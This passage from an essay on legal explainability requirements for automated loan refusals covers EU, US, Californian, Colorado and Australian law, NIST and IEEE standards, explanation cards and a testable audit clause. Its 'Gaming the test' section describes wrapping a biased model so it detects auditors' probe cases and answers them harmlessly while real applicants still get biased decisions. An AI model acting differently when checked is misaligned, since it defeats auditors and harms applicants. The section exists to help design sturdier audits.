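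Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date still applies to provisions without their own date. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, have been postponed. One could argue that the right applies anyway, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already in force, and lawmakers could have named the right if they wanted to postpone it. But the amended Article 111 also exempts operators from the act if their high-risk system was on the market or in use before the Chapter III duties start, unless its design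 changes significantly from that date on. The act's bans on certain practices still apply to these operators, and those whose systems are intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Read literally, Article 111 excludes every credit model in use today, and it could exclude some of them permanently. A private bank that installs its model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might still not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86 in 2030. If the bank retrained the same kind of model on new records, its duty to explain could depend on whether that counted as a significant change in design.

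The penalties are also uncertain. The article that sets the €15 million maximum does not list Article 86 among the duties it covers. Member states must set their own penalties for other infringements. The Commission's AI Office can fine companies for breaking any applicable provision, listed or not, but only for certain systems, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Even for those systems, the amended act largely leaves regulated financial institutions to other authorities.

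### Specific reasons in the United States

For decades, American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and this requirement doesn't depend on any theory of AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The duty applies to every lender, whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

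Regulation B also bars a lender from saying only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not achieve a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The CJEU found the same demand for faithfulness in the word "actually", but these rules are concrete enough for a clerk to apply. An applicant can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and regulators can also take action.

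The commentary requires much less information. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is also unlikely to be helpful. Our 32-year-old might receive a notice that correctly lists "account balance" and "income", but she would not learn from it how much to save.

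The commentary also gives lenders some choice in how to identify the principal reasons, and describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who just passed. The invented scores below show that the two methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

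| | Points for income | Points for balance |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 12 | 8 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 18 |
| Average of those who just passed | 24 | 16 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 4 points behind on income and 10 behind on balance, so her balance is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she is 12 points behind on income and 8 behind on balance, so the main reason is her income. Feature attributions with different baselines disagree in a similar way. With two factors the lender would list both, but with fifty factors and room for four, its choice of method could decide which ones the applicant hears about, and either notice would be lawful.

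The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and makes no exception for those who do not understand their models. These rules date from a time of simple scorecards, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 guidance that a lender cannot excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its technology. A later administration can withdraw the guidance, but doing so would not remove the statutory duty. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone cannot lawfully use it for refusals, which gives the lender a reason to choose a model that people can understand.

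### Disclosure to everyone and explanation to one person

Some newer laws outside Europe require that decisions be explained to individuals, while others only require that the public be informed. California's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, do both. Before using such technology for a significant decision, for example about housing, work or lending, a business must tell people about it. On request, the business must also explain the technology's logic so that the person can understand how it used their data to produce an output about them. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a business can try to argue, as under the GDPR, that they don't apply because a human reviewed the decision. Banks will often have another defence, because the underlying privacy act exempts data that a federal financial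 privacy law already covers.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further in its original form. A company that made an adverse decision with a high-risk system had to state the principal reasons, how much the system had contributed, what types of data it had used, and where the data came from. The company also had to let the person affected correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. This came close to what an applicant would need to contest the decision. Legislators have since revised the act, so the original wording is an example of what a law could require, not a guide to companies' current duties in Colorado.

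Australia's new duty is the clearest example of a requirement that paperwork can satisfy. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of decisions. Anyone who reads the policy can notice if an organisation has failed to include this information. But the duty applies equally to a scorecard and an opaque network, and one accurate paragraph satisfies it for every customer. An applicant refused by a bank would learn that the bank uses a program, but not why it refused her. The disclosure can still help a journalist or regulator find out where such programs are in use.

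### Four letters

We can tell whether a law that demands an explanation has substance by looking at which replies it would reject. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse the 32-year-old without human involvement, and can choose among four replies when she asks for an explanation.

| Letter | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach the required score" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
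| The model's complete formula, without comment | Fails, because it does not pick out the main reasons | Fails | Fails |
| A low balance, when the model had refused her because of her age | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| "With a balance of $14,000, we would have approved you", from the second bank | Passes if the balance was a principal reason and no other is missing | May pass | Unclear |

The first two letters show that explainability can be a criterion in law, because a judge can reject them by reading them, whether or not the applicant is satisfied. Such duties to explain also meet the working test's condition that failure has a consequence, although in the EU the consequence sometimes takes years. The directive's entry in the third row is less certain because the directive requires clarity and does not mention truth, although an explanation of "the logic" that describes some other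 logic is hard to defend.

The fourth letter shows a weakness that these laws share. They give grounds to reject explanations that are empty, unreadable or false, but few grounds to reject those that are true and uninformative. Günther and colleagues' results suggest that such explanations will be common wherever a model is complex and its provider discloses nothing else about it. The CJEU's emphasis on contestation gives judges a way to demand more, such as the range within which the bank's advice holds. American law currently requires less, since it accepts a factor's name without the direction of its effect.

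The third letter fails the legal requirements in every jurisdiction discussed here, but it is the most likely to go undetected. A low balance is an ordinary ground for refusing a loan, so only a comparison with the model would reveal that the stated reason is false. European data protection authorities can demand the information they need for this comparison, and the credit directive obliges lenders to keep records. But an applicant who finds the letter plausible has no reason to complain, so an authority that waits for complaints will mostly investigate unconvincing letters.

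## What must an explainability requirement state to bind a deployed system?

Even if the second bank's letter satisfies the law, a regulator, a bank setting its own policy, or a company contracting to buy a model could demand more. Each would be writing a specification, which *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes as a detailed formulation for developing or validating a system. The paper lists the specification of opaque models as an open problem. An explainability requirement is easier to write, because it only has to specify what certain people must be able to find out about the model.

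### Eight things to settle

| Item | Possible entry for a loan refusal | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The refused applicant | The bank can name people with finance degrees as its readers |
| Object | Her refusal, and how changes in her finances would affect it | A general page about the model counts as an explanation |
| Purpose | Correcting her file and planning a new application | Nobody can say which facts the letter needs |
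| Content | The figures used, the reasons, and advice with its limits | The bank sends whatever its software produces |
| Truth to the model | The model decides as the letter says it would | A plausible false reason is as good as the real one |
| Test and pass mark | Most applicants can predict new decisions | The bank can offer a satisfaction survey as evidence |
| Tester | An auditor with access to the model | The bank marks its own work |
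| Consequence of failure | The bank may not use the model for refusals | Ignoring the requirement costs nothing |

Several of these entries depend on the purpose. *IEEE P7001* (2021), an account of a draft standard on transparency, reports that the standard's working group sometimes struggled to foresee what people might want transparency for. Without a purpose, the group found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance.

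The pass mark also has to be chosen carefully. If the test asks applicants to predict the model's decision in ten new cases, someone who tosses a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. But if nine of the ten cases were refusals, anyone could pass by answering "refuse" every time, so half should be approvals. Applicants may get some cases right by common sense alone, so the tester should put the same questions to people who have not seen the letter. Someone must also decide what share of applicants has to pass. Evidence can show whether a bank reaches that share, but choosing it requires a judgment about how many misled applicants to tolerate.

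### What existing standards settle

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's view of what an explainable system does:

- it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes ("explanation");
- the intended audience understands them ("meaningful");
- they correctly reflect how the system produced its output ("explanation accuracy");
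- it operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits").

The "explanation" principle requires very little by itself, since it is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". The accuracy principle requires the explanation to be correct but deliberately keeps the measure of accuracy flexible, because a reader may need a simple account that omits details. Phillips and colleagues review many possible tests, such as asking people to predict how an output would change if the input changed. A regulator could build a requirement from these tests, but the principles don't specify a passing score or who should do the testing.

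Their last principle is a useful addition to a bank's letter. If an applicant is unlike anyone in the bank's records, the best explanation may be that the model has no sound basis for scoring her.

The IEEE standard comes closer to a test. Its draft names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each group, and an assessor checks whether the system has the feature required at a given level. For users of robots, a manual satisfies level 1, while levels 3 and 4 require answers to "why" and "what if" questions. The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, "from minimally acceptable to stringent", according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

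Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The second bank could therefore comply by giving its loan officers a manual. The drafters say that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and that an assessment should report the level for each group. But a refused applicant does not fit neatly into any of the five groups. She is not the system's user, and the levels for the public begin with telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Checking that a feature is present also does not show that anyone learns from it.

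Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, hoped that a forthcoming ISO document would help specify what counts as "sufficiently" transparent under the AI Act. The document appeared in September 2025 as ISO/IEC TS 6254. According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, it describes methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. Someone must still decide when a bank, for example, has met its objective.

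European standards bodies are also writing standards for the AI Act. Once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A pass mark in a listed standard would therefore have legal effect.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues make the most developed proposal for the content of an explanation. They want providers to attach a card to it, and they formalize the assumptions that the 32-year-old makes about her letter. In their notation, *f*(*x*) is the model's score for an applicant with details *x*, and the bank lends if the score is at least *t*. Her own details are *x*₀, and the approved case in the letter is *x*_C.

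She first assumes monotonicity, meaning that if $14,000 is enough, more money cannot hurt. Formally, take a set 𝕏 of approved cases that includes *x*_C. The set is monotonically increasing in input *j* if

$$f(x+\lambda e_j)\ge t\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathbb{X}\text{ and all }\lambda\ge 0$$

Here λ is the size of the increase, and *e*_j means that only input *j* changes. The second bank's model violates this for balances, because it refuses her at $15,000.

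She also assumes stability of the counterfactual, so that the advice survives small changes in her other details, such as getting two years older. This holds if there are lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* for every input, with *x*_C strictly between them, such that

$$f(x)\ge t\quad\text{for all }x\text{ with }l<x<u$$

The limits define a box around the recommended case, and the model approves everyone inside it. The box may be unbounded on some sides. *x*_C must lie inside the box, not on its border. The first bank approves any balance of $14,000 or more, so to satisfy the definition it would have to recommend slightly more than $14,000, perhaps $14,100.

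Finally, she may assume stability around the input, which means that similar applicants would get the same advice. Here the box surrounds her own details, *x*₀, and

$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ with }l<x<u$$

The model refuses everyone in this box but would approve each of them after the recommended change, in this case another $10,000.

Günther and colleagues prove that when the model could be any continuous function with scores from 0 to 1, a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity for the single case in the letter is not enough, because it covers only people with exactly her age and income and a higher balance, and a random sample would almost never include such a person.

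### A card for a German applicant

The sample card concerns an applicant in a German credit dataset, whom a decision tree refused for having no savings. It advises her to open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 marks. It then gives three further pieces of information:

- The advice holds "as long as you do not open a checking account" and her savings are above 100 marks. Her housing and other credits make no difference.
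- Changes in other details, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may alter the decision.
- The model refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

The warning about the checking account shows why the card is useful. Someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account too, and the original advice gave her no reason not to. The wording still needs work, because "to 100" and "above 100" leave her unsure whether exactly 100 marks is enough. The card also gives no reason for counting a checking account against her, so she might reasonably ask the bank to justify the model.

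The researchers read the limits from the tree. Each question on the path to an approval limits one input, and together these limits form the box in which the advice holds. Finding the box around the applicant also requires accounting for the recommended change. Suppose a tree refuses balances below $5,000, approves those above $13,000, and recommends adding $10,000. Anyone who starts with more than $3,000 will pass $13,000, so the same advice works for all applicants with between $3,000 and $5,000. Someone with $2,000 would reach only $12,000.

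This procedure relies on the structure of a decision tree. With a neural network, a bank might have to test many points in a proposed box and could miss an exception. A bank with a small tree could show people the tree itself, so exact cards are most useful for trees that are too large to read. For example, Günther and colleagues made another card from a tree with up to ten successive questions. The card's advice for getting a prediction of high income is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, with a warning that this fails if the person's education goes beyond a master's.

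They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP to examine a prediction of heart disease. A plot of SHAP values may rise with age even though a particular patient's prediction falls with age, because the shares of the other inputs can change too. To reveal this, the software varies the age of the patient and of similar patients, and records how much each prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction.

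Normally, readers have to know what they may conclude from an explanation. With a card, the provider has to work this out and write it down, which is reasonable because only the provider can run the model. Writing the card may also lead the provider to improve the model. The second bank would have to write that its advice fails at $15,000 and at the age of 34, and it might fix the model rather than send out that card.

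Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, people often failed to use information they were shown, so a longer letter could make matters worse. The card also describes the current model, but an applicant who saves for two years needs to know what happens if the bank replaces that model.

### Ranking methods by legal duty

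Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) instead asked which explanation method best fits the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, they scored ten widely used methods against three sets of duties in the AI Act: explanations for affected people, instructions and human oversight, and technical documentation. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (including whether similar cases get similar explanations) and complexity. ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

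A legal expert on the team judged which properties each duty requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Within each group, the method's score is

$$w=\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s q_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

where *q*ₛ is the rating for property *s* divided by 5, and λₛ is its weight. The overall score is the average of the groups the duty covers. A method scores zero if it cannot do the job at all, for example if it describes only the whole model when the law demands an explanation of one decision.

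SHAP scored highest under all three sets of duties, with 0.80 for explanations to affected people, 0.84 for instructions and oversight, and 0.76 for documentation. Applying the formula to the published ratings gives the following scores for explanations to affected people.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
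| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with SHAP's help) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on full marks for two aspects of faithfulness, naming only the inputs that matter and naming all of them. This is a narrow idea of faithfulness, since two models with identical SHAP values for an applicant may treat her differently if she loses her job. Rating SHAP 3 instead of 5 on both aspects would lower its overall score to 0.67 and put Anchors ahead. Sovrano and colleagues found the same ranking when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this does not test the ratings.

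The scores are presented as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. The ranking also leaves out inherently interpretable models used to make the decisions, so a bank cannot use it to judge whether a scorecard would serve its applicants better than SHAP. No ranking of methods can replace testing the explanations a bank sends, because the same method may inform people about a simple model and mislead them about an erratic one.

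### A vague clause and a testable one

Suppose a regulator writes, "Lenders shall give applicants clear and meaningful explanations of decisions made with AI." The second bank's letter is clear, and if the bank argued that the letter is also meaningful because the applicant can learn from it what to do, nothing in the clause would prove the bank wrong.

The alternative below settles all eight items. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

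| Item | Testable clause |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Each applicant whom the model refuses |
| Object | Her refusal, and how the model would treat her if her balance, income or age changed |
| Purpose | To let her correct her file and plan a new application within two years |
| Content | The figures used and their sources; the main reasons; and the lowest balance from which the model would approve her, at any balance up to $5,000 higher, any income up to 10% higher, and any time in the next two years. At most 5% of letters may say that no such balance exists |
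| Truth to the model | For each of 1,000 letters, the model decides 500 random cases within the stated limits. In at least 990 letters, it must approve all 500 |
| Test and pass mark | Of 200 recent applicants given a letter, 80% predict at least eight of ten new decisions, and this share is at least 20 points higher than among people without one. Volunteers find at least 90 of 100 errors planted in their files |
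| Tester | An independent auditor, who selects the letters and cases and has access to the model in use |
| Consequence of failure | The bank stops using the model for refusals and reconsiders those made since its last successful audit |

The second bank's present model passes the vague clause but cannot satisfy this testable one. If the bank promises the applicant a loan at any balance from $14,000 to $19,000, the auditor will find the refusals at $15,000 and at the age of 34. If its letter honestly admits that no balance guarantees approval, a model that is equally erratic about other applicants will soon exceed the 5% limit.

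The first bank's current letter fails too, because it does not list the figures on file. But that bank only has to rewrite its letter, while the second has to change its model.

If the model refuses 1% of the cases within the stated limits, the truth test's 500 random cases will reveal this about 99% of the time, but they could easily miss a much rarer exception. The whole test takes 500,000 runs, which is little computation for a typical credit model.

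### Gaming the test

A bank that knows the test can try to pass it without giving anyone an informative explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which developers wrap a biased model in a second program. The program detects the artificial cases that methods such as LIME create and returns harmless answers to them, while real people still get the biased decisions. A bank could treat an auditor's cases in the same way.

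The auditor can make this harder by choosing cases that resemble real applicants and by checking past decisions against the model. The best check is what happened to applicants who followed the advice and applied again, because those decisions are real. The bank might also recommend a balance of $40,000 to everyone, since a balance that high is probably enough for approval. The clause prevents this by requiring the bank to give the lowest balance that works. A regulator will not foresee every trick, so it should expect to revise the test.

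### One clause for every use

Fresz and colleagues compared several areas of European and German law and found that they need different explanations.

| Area of law | Reader | Task | Recommended explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors who rely on a model | Laypeople and experts in the subject | Check whether a recommendation is plausible | Feature attributions or similar |
| Right to explanation | Laypeople | Understand a decision and object to it | Counterfactuals together with attributions or similar |
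| Product safety and liability | Machine learning experts | Find defects or show that there are none | An account of the whole model, or an interpretable model |

These differences affect how complete an explanation must be. Someone looking for defects may need only a method that shows whether a model uses a forbidden input, but a director needs to see everything that influenced the recommendation. A clause written for loan refusals would therefore be useless for certifying a care robot.

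But the same eight items apply, with different entries. For the robot, the reader would be a safety engineer, and the test might be how many planted defects she finds. The IEEE draft takes a similar approach. Its drafters wrote general definitions and hoped others would develop more precise ones for areas such as vehicles and healthcare.

Some of the properties have no agreed measure, which is a harder problem. Fresz and colleagues note that methods for evaluating explanations can contradict one another, and decline to say how to validate a system. This is a good reason to test specific claims, such as whether the model approves a balance of $16,000, rather than rely on a general faithfulness score.

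### Secrets and costs

Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together could expose how a system works, even though one alone may not. Cards reveal more than single queries because each one describes a whole region of the model's decisions. A decision tree ten questions deep can have up to 1,024 endpoints, and enough cards would reveal many of them. The auditor's access is less of a problem, since a duty of confidentiality can cover it. But a bank cannot give thousands of people reliable advice about its model and keep the model entirely secret.

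The cost depends mostly on the tests with people. Günther and colleagues expect that software can fill in the cards from templates, and a bank can also automate the truth test. But recruiting 200 applicants every year would burden a small lender. A company that sells one model to many lenders could pay for that test once, if they all send the same letter. Regulators can also reserve the full clause for important decisions. The IEEE drafters similarly recommend choosing the level of transparency after assessing what harm a system could do.

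### Who holds the evidence

A bank may be unable to explain a refusal because it lacks the necessary records. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out that an AI-assisted decision often passes through models, data sources and business rules controlled by different organisations. The company that owes the explanation may therefore have only part of the evidence. Its logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds. Since suppliers also update their models, the company can find it impossible to tell which configuration produced a decision.

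A requirement that ignores the possibility that a bank lacks its supplier's records will either punish banks for what they cannot know or excuse them all. It should make the bank obtain the records before it uses the system, through a contract that obliges the supplier to provide them. If the supplier refuses, the bank has to choose another system. This is strict, but the applicant had no say in the bank's choice of supplier.

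For each refusal, the bank would need to keep:

- the applicant's details as the model received them, and where they came from;
- the version of the model, with its settings, thresholds and any later rules;
- the prompt and retrieved documents, if it used a language model;
- the output, any change made by a loan officer, and the letter sent.

The IEEE draft has a similar requirement for accident investigators. At level 1, the system must have a recording device like an aircraft's flight recorder, and by level 4 it must also record the reasons for high-level decisions. Fresz and colleagues add that when an explanation is open to interpretation, the person who relied on it should record how they understood it. Such records contain personal data, so the requirement must also specify who may read them and when the bank must delete them.

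Good records also help with the gap in the cards. If the bank replaces its model a year after the refusal, it can check the advice in every outstanding letter against the new model and write to the applicants whose advice is out of date. The 32-year-old would learn at 33 that $14,000 is no longer enough, while she still has a year to save.
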